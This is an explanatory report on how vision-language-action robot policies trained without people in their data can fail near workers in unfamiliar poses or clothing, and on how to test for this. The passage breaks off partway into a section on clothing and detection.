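# Safety of vision-language-action robots near people in unfamiliar poses and clothing

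## What these robot policies are and why people are missing from their training data

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that maps camera images and a language instruction directly to robot motion commands. For example, given pictures of a table and the instruction "put the cans in the bin", the network outputs the movements of the arm and gripper. Google DeepMind introduced the approach in July 2023 with RT-2. University labs, start-ups and chip makers have since built many more, including OpenVLA, Physical Intelligence's π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T. Manufacturers want to put these robots in factories and eventually in homes, where people will walk past, kneel, reach across the table and dress for different jobs and weather.

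The safety question is what a robot controlled by a vision-language-action (VLA) policy does when a person near it looks like nothing in its training data. Most VLA policies learned from recordings in which the robot works alone, so nearly any person is unlike what they were trained on, regardless of posture, build or clothing.

### One control cycle

A VLA policy runs in a loop. In each cycle, the network receives an image from each camera, the instruction and, often, the current positions of the robot's joints. The large part of the network, an encoder, turns the images and words into lists of numbers. It is usually a vision-language model first trained on images and text from the web. An action decoder then converts the numbers into motion. RT-2 does this much as a chatbot generates text, picking one of 256 possible values for each direction in which the hand can shift or turn, and another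 for the gripper. π0 instead outputs continuous motion, at up to 50 commands a second. Some designs, such as GR00T N1 and Figure AI's Helix, pair a slow network that interprets the scene with a fast one that moves the robot, so the fast one may be acting on a slightly outdated interpretation.

Many policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands predicted at once, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the network receives another image. The policies in *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) are smaller diffusion models rather than VLAs, but they use the same cycle, predicting 16 steps and running 8 before predicting again. If the robot runs those steps at 15 per second, the rate at which the data was recorded, it moves for about half a second without using a new image. A hand moving at one metre per second travels half a metre in that time.

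A conventional robot that works near people divides the job up. One program detects people and outputs their positions, a planner computes a path that keeps a set distance from those positions, and a controller drives the motors along the path. An engineer can test each program alone: feed the detector a thousand pictures of crouching workers and count the misses, or give the planner an invented position and check the path. After a collision, the logs help to show which program failed. (Plenty of industrial robots have no person detection at all and rely on a fence.)

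A VLA policy, by contrast, can only be tested as a whole, by giving it images and checking the motion it produces. Its layers may well contain a pattern that corresponds to a person, but the network has no output such as "person, 0.6 metres, left" for a tester to compare with the truth, and no line of code specifies the minimum distance.

A Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in the summer of 2026 contrasts "deterministic" industrial robots with "probabilistic" humanoids. That distinction is a bit loose, because a network with fixed weights and a fixed random seed produces the same motion for the same image every time. But a camera never captures the same image of a working person twice, and nobody can list in advance what the network will output for all the images it has never received.

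### Learning by copying

The motion in the training data comes from people who remotely drive the robot through tasks while a computer records the camera images and commands. These recordings are called teleoperation data. The DROID collectors held virtual-reality hand controllers, and the robot arm followed their hands. In the other common arrangement, the operator moves a "leader" device and the robot copies its motions. *Pixel Motion Diffusion is What We Need for Robot Control* (2025) used this method to record 1,000 episodes on a seven-jointed arm, with at least 100 demonstrations per task.

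Behaviour cloning means training a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action for each observation. Each moment of a recording supplies an observation *o*, an instruction *ℓ* and the action *a* that the operator took. Training adjusts the network π to make the average of

L( π(*o*, *ℓ*), *a* )

as small as possible, where L measures how far the predicted action lies from the recorded one. (Diffusion models get there by a more roundabout error term, but the recorded action is still the target.) The average runs over recorded observations and nothing else. Whatever the network would do with any other picture, sensible or dangerous, leaves the training error exactly where it was.

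Suppose a robot learned to sort cans from recordings made in an empty workspace, which show only a table, some cans, a bin and the robot's own gripper. The operator in these recordings is always reaching, grasping, lifting or dropping. The operator would surely have stopped for a person's hand, but none ever appeared, so the data contain no examples of slowing down or pulling back for one. If a co-worker later reaches for the same can as the robot, the network still outputs an action chunk, because it outputs one for every image. That chunk quite likely resembles what the operator did in the most similar empty scene, which was to reach for the can and pick it up. Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded a similar task for *HABIT*, in which operators cleared cans in an empty workspace to provide a comparison for the team's recordings of people and robots sharing a table.

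This mismatch between training data and conditions of use is called distribution shift. An input is in-distribution if it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution if it doesn't. Even a small change can make an input out-of-distribution. Khazatsky and colleagues trained policies to open a desk drawer, put an eraser inside and close it again, using 50 demonstrations of the task. When they put extra objects inside the drawer, every policy failed, including those also trained on the 76,000 trajectories in the DROID dataset.

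More varied data helps with the things it varies. Averaged over six tasks, policies trained partly on DROID beat the next best method by 17 percentage points in altered scenes. Khazatsky and colleagues also compared two subsets of 7,362 trajectories each, and the subset drawn from many scenes gave better results in altered conditions than the one limited to 20 scenes. They ran ten trials per setting, so the figures for single tasks are rough. Recordings of more kinds of people would presumably also make robots behave more steadily around new people, but the large datasets contain almost no such recordings.

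### What the large datasets contain

DROID covers a wide variety of places. Fifty collectors spent a year recording 350 hours of robot work in 564 scenes across 52 buildings, including kitchens, offices and bedrooms. Their software periodically told them to nudge the robot's base, move the cameras, change the lighting, or add and remove objects. The researchers analysed the dataset's diversity by task, object, scene, camera viewpoint and the places where the gripper closes. Neither the software's instructions nor the analysis dealt with bystanders. The collection protocol treats a person in the picture as an error, listing "teleoperator in camera view" alongside "camera cannot see robot" as examples of common mistakes. Stray people may still appear in the background of the footage, but the protocol gave operators no reason to demonstrate steering around them.

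*BridgeData V2* (Walke, Black and colleagues, 2023) contains 60,096 trajectories from 24 environments, and most of the data came from seven toy kitchens. Operators drove the arm in 50,365 trajectories, and a scripted program produced the other 9,731, which were pick-and-place attempts. The dataset covers 13 skills that all act on objects, from pushing and stacking to folding cloth, turning faucets and zipping zippers.

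Open X-Embodiment pools existing collections from 22 kinds of robot, about 1.4 million trajectories by Khazatsky and colleagues' count. AgiBot World adds two-armed tasks on humanoids. The evidence that the robot works alone in both datasets comes from Song and colleagues, who write that these datasets, along with DROID, BridgeData V2 and others, assume the robot is the only active agent in the workspace. Song and colleagues are presenting a dataset meant to fill this gap, so they have some reason to overstate it, and a pool as mixed as Open X-Embodiment could easily include a few recordings with a person in them. Still, as a description of most of the data, their statement fits what the DROID and BridgeData V2 researchers report about their own methods.

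Some datasets do include people. Song and colleagues discuss two earlier ones that pair a person with robot actions. In HARMONIC, the person drives the robot as an assistive tool, so the only human present is the one giving the commands. In LiHRA, the robot executes scripted motions while a person reacts around it. The recordings were intended for software that monitors risk, and a policy that cloned them would learn to keep following the script. In HABIT, another person shares the workspace in all 10,563 episodes.

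People are probably missing from the data for practical reasons. These research groups wanted robots that could handle new objects in new rooms, and a bystander doesn't help with that. Recording with a second person takes more labour, and that person has to stand within reach of an arm that somebody else is controlling through a headset. An operator's body in the shot could also harm training, since the network might learn to rely on the operator's posture, a cue that is absent when the robot runs on its own. Song and colleagues add that yielding (moving out of a person's way) is missing because nobody can demonstrate it without a person to yield to, not because of how hard it is to learn.

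### People in the pretraining

The vision-language model inside a VLA policy has already processed an enormous number of web pictures, including some of people crouching, lying down, or wearing hard hats or carnival suits. The robot may therefore already be able to recognize people.

The underlying vision-language model probably does, in a sense, recognize people in unfamiliar poses, and it can often describe pictures of them well. But it learned from pictures paired with text. A photograph of a kneeling man may have a caption, but it has no record of what a robot arm two feet away from him should do. The model learns to connect images to motion later, from robot data that doesn't include people like him. The encoder may therefore represent him well even though the decoder hasn't been trained to use that representation.

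Some knowledge carries over from pretraining to motion. RT-2 handled new tasks better than its predecessor RT-1, which had trained on robot data alone. That is encouraging for a robot that must pick up an unfamiliar toy, because the instruction refers to the toy and the robot data already contain thousands of grasps. With a bystander, the instruction is still about the cans, and the robot data contain no examples of giving up a reach because somebody was in the way. Good captions don't show whether enough knowledge carries over to protect a person, so this has to be measured.

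Some developers add videos of people doing tasks, as NVIDIA did for GR00T N1. A robot can learn how to do a task from the many human hands in these videos, but it can't learn to keep clear of hands, because the videos have no robot in them.

### Where the robots work in late 2026

City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* reports, citing the research firm International Data, that nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of these robots may not be in use, and those that are may not work near people. Early in 2026, Akash Gupta, whose company sells warehouse software, wrote in Automated Warehouse's *Humanoids in warehouses* that most of the deployments making headlines were still pilots.

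Agility Robotics, an American company, has one of the longer records. Its two-legged robot Digit began commercial work in 2024 at an Atlanta warehouse run by the logistics firm GXO. By September 2026 the company's robots had logged more than 65,000 hours, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026), which lists GXO, Schaeffler, Amazon and Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm among the firms that have tested or deployed them. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* states that each humanoid it has deployed in the field operates behind physical safety barriers, in what the industry calls a workcell, so those hours should not be counted as experience of working beside people. Mint reports that the company's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, and McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* describes barriers about waist high. A waist-high barrier keeps people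 from walking in, but they can presumably still lean over it, and the robot's cameras can still pick them up.

Agility intends to change this with Digit 5, which it designed to share a floor with people without fencing. The company unveiled the robot on 15 September 2026 (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* describes a separate safety controller that makes the robot respond if someone comes too close, and gives the first half of 2027 for early access and the end of that year for general availability. At the end of 2026, fence-free work is therefore still a design goal, and the 129-kilogram robot could fall over if it lost power.

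Digit isn't a clear example of a VLA policy either. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes a learned model that controls the robot's body, but such a model can coordinate legs and arms without taking camera images or an instruction as input.

Volvo Cars comes closer to the training described above. Its plant in Ghent, Belgium, is teaching Hexagon's AEON humanoids to place components into two fixtures by imitation learning, the family of methods that includes behaviour cloning. As of late November 2026, the robots were still being trained and validated, and none was doing production work. Potter's *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers* gives the first half of 2027 for a wider pilot and mid-2027 as the target for production. AEON rolls on wheels, weighs about 60 kilograms and can travel at 2.4 metres per second.

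In China, the bearing maker ZhaoFeng has used Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics to load and move parts for a year. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they have run for around 1,000 hours and handled more than 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98 percent. To maintain that rate on the production line, the engineers had to keep refining their datasets, because oil stains, changing light and people moving about the factory caused distribution shift. The success rate does not measure how close the robots came to people.

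South Korea still requires fences around industrial robots, but its industry ministry approved an exception on 13 October 2026. Capital's *Coreea de Sud dă undă verde roboților umanoizi în fabrici* reports that 20 two-legged robots from Robros may work without full separation from employees at four firms, in chip packaging, car parts, shipbuilding and refrigerated logistics. Additional safety standards apply to these tests. According to DonanımHaber's *Güney Kore ilk adımı attı*, the government plans to use the data when it revises the general rules. The tests could provide early evidence on humanoids that share space with workers.

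It is much harder to find out which of these robots run an end-to-end VLA policy in daily production than where they are deployed. Figure AI and Google DeepMind have published VLA models for robots (Helix and Gemini Robotics), but that doesn't show that robots use them throughout a working shift. Descriptions of Digit, AEON and Kuavo use the terms "whole-body control", "imitation learning" and "datasets", which could all apply to a robot that relies on a conventional program to make decisions about people. Anyone who has to approve such a robot will need to ask the supplier whether a single network turns camera images into motion commands and, if so, whether any people were in the robot's workspace when the operators recorded its training data.

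## How an unfamiliar person makes the policy fail

Suppose the can-sorting robot works beside someone in a hooded coverall, who crouches to pick up a dropped bottle and then reaches across the table. The robot stays out of that person's way only if the images of the person change its motion, the new motion is safe, and it starts soon enough. A VLA policy can fail at any of these points, and the failures have different causes and look different to an observer. A tester who only counts collisions won't know what to fix.

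Researchers have observed parts of this failure with reaching hands, seated partners, moving objects and faulty cameras. Applying their results to a crouching worker in a coverall is an inference.

### The person has no effect on the motion

In the simplest failure, the arm follows the same path at the same speed as it would in an empty workspace and hits whatever is in the way. Training on data that contains no people makes this likely.

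The nearest measurements involve objects rather than people. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, tested π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0, on SafeLIBERO, a collision test based on LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks. Without added safety software, the policy avoided collisions in 23.1 percent of trials. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, found collisions in 65.62 percent of simulated trials with moving hazards. Both papers present a safety filter, which gave the researchers a reason to choose scenes where an unprotected policy does badly. A collision also doesn't prove that the obstacle had no effect on the policy, since the arm may have swerved too little.

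A tester can check whether the policy responds to a person without putting anyone near a moving robot. The tester records the same scene with and without the person, feeds both sets of images to the policy, and compares the commands. Many policies start from random noise, so the tester should fix the random seed or sample many action chunks. If adding the person changes the commands no more than a new seed does, the person has no measurable effect on the motion. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes simulated tasks in which the arm has to get past a human hand.

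### The person changes the motion, but nobody demonstrated a safe response

The arm might slow down, twitch, or stop in the person's path and then carry on. Song and colleagues saw a similar failure while developing HABIT. In their early recordings of waste sorting, the robot's operators paused in place when the person approached, and the policy trained on those recordings frequently collided with the person. After the researchers told the operators to pull the arms back, the policy learned to avoid the person.

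The operators had never demonstrated a collision, so why did pausing lead to one? A paused arm is still in the way. A paused arm also looks much like a moving arm in a single image, so the network may have learned from nearly identical pictures that it should sometimes stop and sometimes continue. (The second explanation is a guess.)

Even good demonstrations cover only the conflicts that occurred in them. HABIT pairs the robot with one person at a time, and when Song and colleagues later tried two people, collisions occurred only when both moved at once. A crouching worker creates other new conflicts. Pulling the arm back toward the robot's base is sensible when the person stands across the table, but the arm could hit someone kneeling beside the base.

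### Responses tied to the wrong cue

Even if the training data contain people and the operators always moved the arm away from them, the policy may learn to respond not to the people but to something that appeared with them, such as an orange vest. It would then move the arm away from orange vests but into a person in a grey coverall who was in its path.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) identified this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* and also called it causal misidentification. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the learner receives every input the expert had but has no information about which inputs caused the expert's actions. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee from recordings in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot can learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, which works every time until somebody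 moves the bowl.

The misleading cue can also be the robot's own motion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that copy their previous action, which is usually a good prediction of the next one. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* describes a similar problem in a simulated household robot that a student trained for a Stanford challenge. The network used the joint positions to continue whatever motion was under way. Its error on held-out recordings was low, but when it controlled the robot, the robot jittered in place. A policy that does this could be especially bad near people, because the robot should end its current motion when a person arrives.

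More recent work usually calls the problem shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first, so the camera position determined the action regardless of the instruction.

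Xing and colleagues also work out when such shortcuts become available. Let *u* stand for the factors that should determine the action, such as an arm reaching for the can, and *v* for those that shouldn't, such as the colour of the vest. A shortcut is possible when the two are not independent in the training data:

p(*u*, *v*) ≠ p(*u*) p(*v*)

The researchers measure the dependence with normalized mutual information. It is 0 when *v* carries no information about *u* and 1 when each completely determines the other. For a dataset made of two equal parts that share no values of *u* or *v*, and in which the two are independent within each part, it equals

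4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total entropy (variety, in bits) of *u* and *v* within the two parts.

Suppose half the recordings show an empty workspace, and the other half show a person in an orange vest who always reaches in the same way. Neither half has any variety, so C = 0 and the dependence is 1. The vest predicts the operator's retreat as well as the arm does, so the training error is the same whichever one the policy relies on. With four equally common reaches and four equally common vest colours, C = 2 + 2 = 4 and the dependence falls to 0.5. It stays above zero because a vest still appears in every recording with a person and in no others. Hanging an empty vest over a chair in some of the recordings without a person would reduce the dependence further, because vests would then appear in both halves.

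The size of a dataset is a poor guide to how a policy will handle an unfamiliar person. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) suggests that even a successful policy may only be interpolating between memorized motions, which it selects by the scene's appearance. Training methods help to some extent. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to direct training toward relevant parts of the image. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.1 percent average success on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the appearance of simulated scenes. Its method beat the best competing method by 11.4 points but still failed about three trials in ten.

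None of these experiments shows a robot yielding to a vest rather than to the person wearing it. Song and colleagues deliberately varied clothing colour in their data and found that the policy still yielded fairly well to people wearing colours it had never encountered. A supplier who recorded everyone in the same company uniform has no such evidence. The supplier can test this by having the same person make the same reach in different clothes, and then by placing the empty clothes on the table.

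### What the cameras see at close range

The robot's cameras often capture only part of a person. HABIT's robot has a camera on each wrist and one on a pole between its arms, at about the height of a chest or head camera on a humanoid. The central camera has a 100-degree field of view. If that angle is horizontal, the picture covers a strip about 48 centimetres wide at a distance of 20 centimetres (2 × 20 × tan 50°), which a person's bent back could fill. A wrist camera next to someone's hand may show only a glove and part of a sleeve.

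At this range, the usual signs of a person are out of frame and the image is mostly fabric. An unfamiliar garment can change most of the image even when the person's build and movement are ordinary. Crouching has a similar effect, because the camera sees the person's back instead of their arms and face. The whole-body pictures in the vision-language model's pretraining may not help much with such views, and tests of person detectors on full figures don't show whether the policy can handle them.

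Faces seem to matter little, at least for policies trained around people. Song and colleagues retrained π0.5 on recordings with blurred faces, and success on each of six tasks changed by at most one trial in 20. They conclude that the policy relies on posture, arm motion and the surrounding workspace. A bulky coverall or a mascot suit alters both posture and arm motion.

The unfamiliar image can also make the task fail. The network uses the same pictures to place the gripper, and a patterned sleeve beside the can may shift its estimate of where the can is. In HABIT's tests with new clothing colours and body shapes, failed manipulation caused most of the drop in success. The gripper closes on air, drops a can or tries again and again. These failures can still endanger the person, because they keep a moving gripper near the person's hands for longer, and the dropped object may be heavy or sharp.

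### When a body blocks a camera

A person's back or hand can completely cover a camera lens. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, name a worker's hand as one cause of a black camera view. They trained π0.5 and GR00T on simulated LIBERO tasks, then either blacked out one camera or froze it on an old image. A freeze normally comes from a sensor or communication fault, but it shows what happens when the policy receives a clear but outdated image.

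Both policies did well with normal images. When the scene camera's image was black, π0.5 succeeded 28.9 percent of the time and GR00T 51.6 percent. When the wrist camera's image was black, the rates were 13.1 percent for π0.5 and 12.2 percent for GR00T. Success was under 10 percent when the image from either camera was frozen.

The robots also failed differently depending on whether the wrist view was black or frozen. On one group of tasks, the robot running π0.5 disturbed other objects in 5.3 percent of episodes when the wrist view was black from the start and in 42.7 percent when it was frozen. Contact forces never stayed above 100 newtons for five or more time steps with the black view, but did in 36 percent of episodes with the frozen one. With GR00T, at least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 3.3 percent of episodes with the black view and in 82 percent with the frozen one.

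An operator may not notice a frozen camera right away. For the first 20 steps (one second at the simulator's rate), the commands pointed in almost the same direction as they would have with live images. Between 2.5 and 4 seconds, they were almost unrelated to the normal direction. A black view changed the motion immediately, and the gripper opened and closed at the wrong times. When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4 percent of episodes. Without readings of the robot's own position, the drop rate rose to 28.7 percent.

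When a person's back blocks a camera, the image is still bright and up to date, unlike a black or frozen one, but the objects are missing from it. In the closest test to this, Suh and colleagues removed the objects from the wrist camera's image and left them visible to the scene camera. Success fell from about 95 percent to between 0 and 2.7 percent, so the scene camera did not make up for the wrist camera. This suggests that a person visible only to the scene camera may also affect the robot's motion less than one would hope, though Suh and colleagues did not test this.

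Success followed a similar pattern on a real WidowX arm, which was tested ten times per condition. The robot completed all ten trials with normal images, nine when the scene camera's image was black, five when it was frozen, and none when the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the robot touched something it shouldn't have.

Training on images with random blackouts restored much of the lost success, but some repairs increased unwanted contact. When the researchers replaced a black scene view with an average of normal image features, π0.5's success rate rose from 22.7 to 64.7 percent, but the share of episodes with disturbed objects doubled from 6.7 to 13.3 percent. A robot that keeps working with a blocked camera may therefore be more dangerous than one that stops.

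### Wrong gestures and early starts

Some failures involve a person who is directing or helping the robot. If the policy misreads a gesture, the arm moves to the wrong place. The person expects it to go somewhere else and may have a hand in its path. This can be hard to spot as a safety problem because the motion is still smooth and prompt.

Song and colleagues note that the robot's cameras often can't show exactly what someone is pointing at, and new body shapes increased gesture errors in their tests. Thick gloves that hide the fingers, or a worker pointing upward from a crouch, would plausibly make this worse. A test of gesture understanding has to leave the target out of the spoken or written instruction. When the instruction already identified which donut to serve, a policy that had never trained with people did about as well as one that had.

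A robot can also act before the person has finished. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Assist*, trace one cause to action chunks. For example, the operator in a recording might hold a screwdriver and wait until a seated partner puts out a hand. Half a second before the hand appears, the image still shows a partner who isn't ready, but the chunk paired with it already includes the start of the handover. The network therefore learns to begin some handovers when it should wait. Xu and colleagues call this action leakage.

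A π0.5 policy had to hold an object for five minutes while the partner sat still. In two runs that executed 12 steps per chunk, the robot started an average of seven premature handovers and drifted by about a metre. Executing fewer steps per chunk reduced the problem but did not remove its cause. The researchers also noticed more false starts when the partner moved around, which is a concern for work beside someone who kneels, leans and stands up again.

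Song and colleagues found a different cause. In their early recordings, the person pointed immediately after the robot received its instruction, so the instruction alone predicted when to start. The trained robot moved before the gesture. After the researchers randomized the delay between instruction and gesture, the robot stayed still for up to four minutes, although the longest delay in the data was 30 seconds.

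### The right response, too late

Even if the policy responds correctly to each image, the robot may hit a person who moves before the next one arrives. Song and colleagues executed four commands from each chunk before giving the policy a new image. At 10 commands per second, the rate of their recordings, those four commands take 0.4 seconds. A person walking briskly at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in that time.

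The network also needs time to compute, typically tens to hundreds of milliseconds according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the two delays combine. Let E be the time spent executing commands between images and I the time from sending an image to receiving new commands. If the robot stands still while the network computes (synchronous execution), the reaction time lies between I and 2I + E. If the robot keeps executing the old chunk while the network computes (asynchronous execution), it lies between I and I + E. The delay is longest when the person steps in just after the camera has captured an image, because the robot must first finish a cycle based on an image that doesn't show them.

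Lu and colleagues measured I for π0.5 as 80 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card, and 303 milliseconds on the cheaper RTX 4060. With E = 0.4 seconds and a person moving at 1.6 metres per second, the formulas give these values:

| Graphics card | While the network computes | Average delay and distance | Longest delay and distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | Robot waits | 0.32 s, 0.5 m | 0.56 s, 0.9 m |
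| RTX 4090 | Robot keeps moving | 0.28 s, 0.4 m | 0.48 s, 0.8 m |
| RTX 4060 | Robot waits | 0.65 s, 1.0 m | 1.01 s, 1.6 m |
| RTX 4060 | Robot keeps moving | 0.50 s, 0.8 m | 0.70 s, 1.1 m |

Computers that fit on a robot can be even slower. Agarwal measured 343 milliseconds per π0.5 call on such hardware, or 177.3 milliseconds after reducing the model's computation. The distances in the table only run until the first new command arrives. The arm then needs more time to brake or move away, and any calculation of a safe separation distance should include that time.

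The obvious fix is to use new images more often, and Xu and colleagues saw some benefit from this in a study with 16 participants. The robot bumped a participant's hand an average of 0.5 times per session when it executed 12 steps at a time, and 0.06 times when it executed four. The 12-step version also had software to prevent false starts, but seven of its eight bumps happened where that software was inactive, so the researchers attribute the extra bumps to its slower reactions.

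But frequent updates can make the task fail. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, had a π0.5 robot pick cubes from a conveyor belt. One version of the policy barely moved in the first steps of each chunk, so when it received new images too soon, it kept repeating the slow start. It worked best with 15 steps per chunk, while a version with less training worked best with five. The student's robot in *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control* went from roughly 30 to 100 percent success on navigation when it executed 50 actions at a time. That took about two seconds, in which a person can walk more than three metres. A developer who tunes for task success can therefore produce a robot that reacts too slowly to people.

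Li and colleagues tried a method that ends a chunk early and takes a new image when the predicted actions are uncertain. This didn't solve the problem, because the extra computation caused delays and the uncertainty could be low just as an object was about to move. Their fast belt ran at five centimetres per second, and a walking person moves 32 times as fast.

### Matching failures to tests

Several of these failures can happen in one trial, so each test below changes as little as possible. Tests that could end in contact should start with a dummy arm or with the person out of reach.

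| Failure | What an observer sees | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The person has no effect on the motion | Same path and speed as in an empty workspace | Compare commands for matched images with and without the person; repeat in other clothing to find false cues |
| No safe response in the data | Arm slows, twitches or stops in the person's path, then continues | Stage approaches from the front, the side and below; count retreats and pauses separately |
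| Body or clothing disturbs the image | Missed grasps, drops, repeated attempts, sudden changes of direction | Put sleeves, gloves and fabric in front of each camera in turn; record contact, speed and drops as well as success |
| Misread gesture | Smooth motion to the wrong target | Point at each target equally often, with gloves and from a crouch, and leave the target out of the instruction |
| Early start | Arm drifts or begins a handover while the person is still working | Make the robot wait for several minutes beside a person who is still, then beside one who moves about |
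| Late response | Arm retreats correctly, but after contact or a near miss | Move a dummy arm into the workspace at random moments and time the first changed command; report the longest delay |

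## Choosing which poses and clothing to test

Every test in the table above needs a person or a dummy, and someone has to choose clothing and actions that suit the site. Tests for a shipyard need welding masks, those for a chip plant need cleanroom suits, and those for a theme park may well need a mascot suit.

Published tests of VLA policies have changed clothing colour, body shape and hand posture, but none appears to have used a full costume or a worker who crouches or lies down. The reasons for including such people come mostly from research on person detectors, programs that draw a box around each person in an image. Researchers have tested these detectors on unusual poses and clothing for years, mainly for use on cars and tractors.

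### Start with who enters the site

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes how they listed the conditions in which their person-detection software has to work, called its operational design domain. The software stops a robot arm when a person comes near. Each entry in the list states a limit and the assumption behind it. People are assumed to walk at up to 1.6 metres per second, move their arms and legs at up to 2 metres per second, and accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. Body sizes come from an international standard on human measurements, and the list also covers lighting, shadows, objects that hide people, and things that people carry, such as tool boxes. The researchers made the list because nobody can write an exact definition of what a person looks like, so the data have to serve as the specification.

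Their example admits only trained workers who follow the safety rules. That assumption excludes many people, so somebody at the site should check whether it's true. The simplest way is to observe the area for a whole week, including the cleaning shift, repairs, deliveries and visits. A mechanic clearing a jam kneels or lies under the equipment. The robot may see only the legs of an electrician on a ladder. A visitor in a wheelchair is lower than a standing worker and has a different outline, and someone reaching around a rack shows only one arm. In winter, many of these people may be wearing thick coats.

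Rarity is a poor reason to leave a pose out of the tests. Someone lying on the floor is rare in most factories, but that person can't step out of the robot's way. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues included fallen people in their orchard recordings for this reason in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017).

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, trains and tests its perception software on its own recordings of people in costumes, holding various items, or using wheelchairs, skateboards or roller skates.

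### Poses that detectors miss

Pezzementi and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), filmed eleven people from a tractor in a Florida orange grove and from a pickup truck in a Pennsylvania apple orchard. The dataset contains 76,662 labelled images, which show people standing, walking, crouching and climbing ladders, and mannequins falling and lying on the ground. The researchers trained four detectors on part of the data and tested them on the rest.

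They counted people who were lying, falling or on a ladder as "unusual" and everyone else, including people who were crouching, as "typical". Their score averages the detection rate over several settings. These range from one false alarm per thousand images to one per ten images, and from a loose to a strict match between the detector's box and the person. A low score can therefore result from badly placed boxes as well as missed people.

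| Detector | Typical poses | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| MS-CNN | 59.5 | 19.1 |
| RPN+BF | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| DetectNet | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| The team's own detector | 62.7 | 41.1 |

MS-CNN and RPN+BF, which were among the best detectors for city pedestrians at the time, both lost more than two thirds of their score. The team's own detector had separate templates for wide, low body shapes and lost about a third. Tall weeds partly hid the mannequins on the ground, which explains some of the difference.

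The share of unusual poses in the training data seems to strongly affect how well a detector finds people in those poses. When the team trained its detector only on the orange grove, where about one label in 17 showed an unusual pose, it scored 13.0 on those poses. When they trained it only on the apple orchard, where the share was about one in six, it scored 37.6. The two versions scored almost the same overall, at 46.6 and 47.2. However, the apple orchard probably also supplied most of the unusual poses in the test, so the comparison may favor the detector trained there. Adding a large set of city street images to the full training data lowered the score on unusual poses from 41.1 to 38.1. If a robot supplier responds to a question about kneeling workers by saying it has trained on more people, it should therefore have to say what those people were doing.

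The same data support adding two more entries to the test list, people who are mostly hidden and people who are still. The team's detector scored 67.3 on people who were mostly visible and 16.8 on people who were less than 30 percent visible, which usually meant a single arm, leg or head. Even human annotators found many of those images hard without the neighbouring video frames. The detector scored 70.4 on people in motion and 56.4 on people who stayed still. The still people were more often far away or partly hidden, but a test list with only people walking up to the robot would leave out this harder group.

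These detectors are almost ten years old, and current ones would surely score higher, but the problem remains. Fraunhofer IKS's *Person and Object Detection* lists unusual poses, partly hidden bodies and unknown objects among the cases in which conventional person detectors often fail. The institute develops a system meant to fix this and gives no failure rates.

The angle of view matters as well as the pose. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested an image classifier, Inception-v3, on rendered 3D models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles and the rest things like traffic lights. The classifier identified 83 percent of ordinary views correctly, but with random rotations and positions, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09 percent. The random test was somewhat unfair, because it included views such as a school bus upside down or very far away. A more practical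 finding is that a turn of about 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to make a correct answer wrong.

None of the 30 objects was a person, and people can bend in ways that a bus can't. Still, the result is a good reason to treat "kneeling" as a range of images. A tester should have the worker kneel facing the robot, side-on and with their back to it, at more than one distance. Alcorn and colleagues also trained a classifier on the odd poses of their 30 objects, but this helped it only a little with other objects of the same kinds. By analogy, a robot that has learned to avoid one kneeling worker may not avoid another, so each test should be repeated with different people.

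### Clothing that detectors miss

The best experiment on clothing comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h at night toward an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. Each car's automatic braking system used at least one camera, and two also used radar. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes under a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with three-centimetre-wide reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The street lighting was either off or set to 10 or 20 lux.

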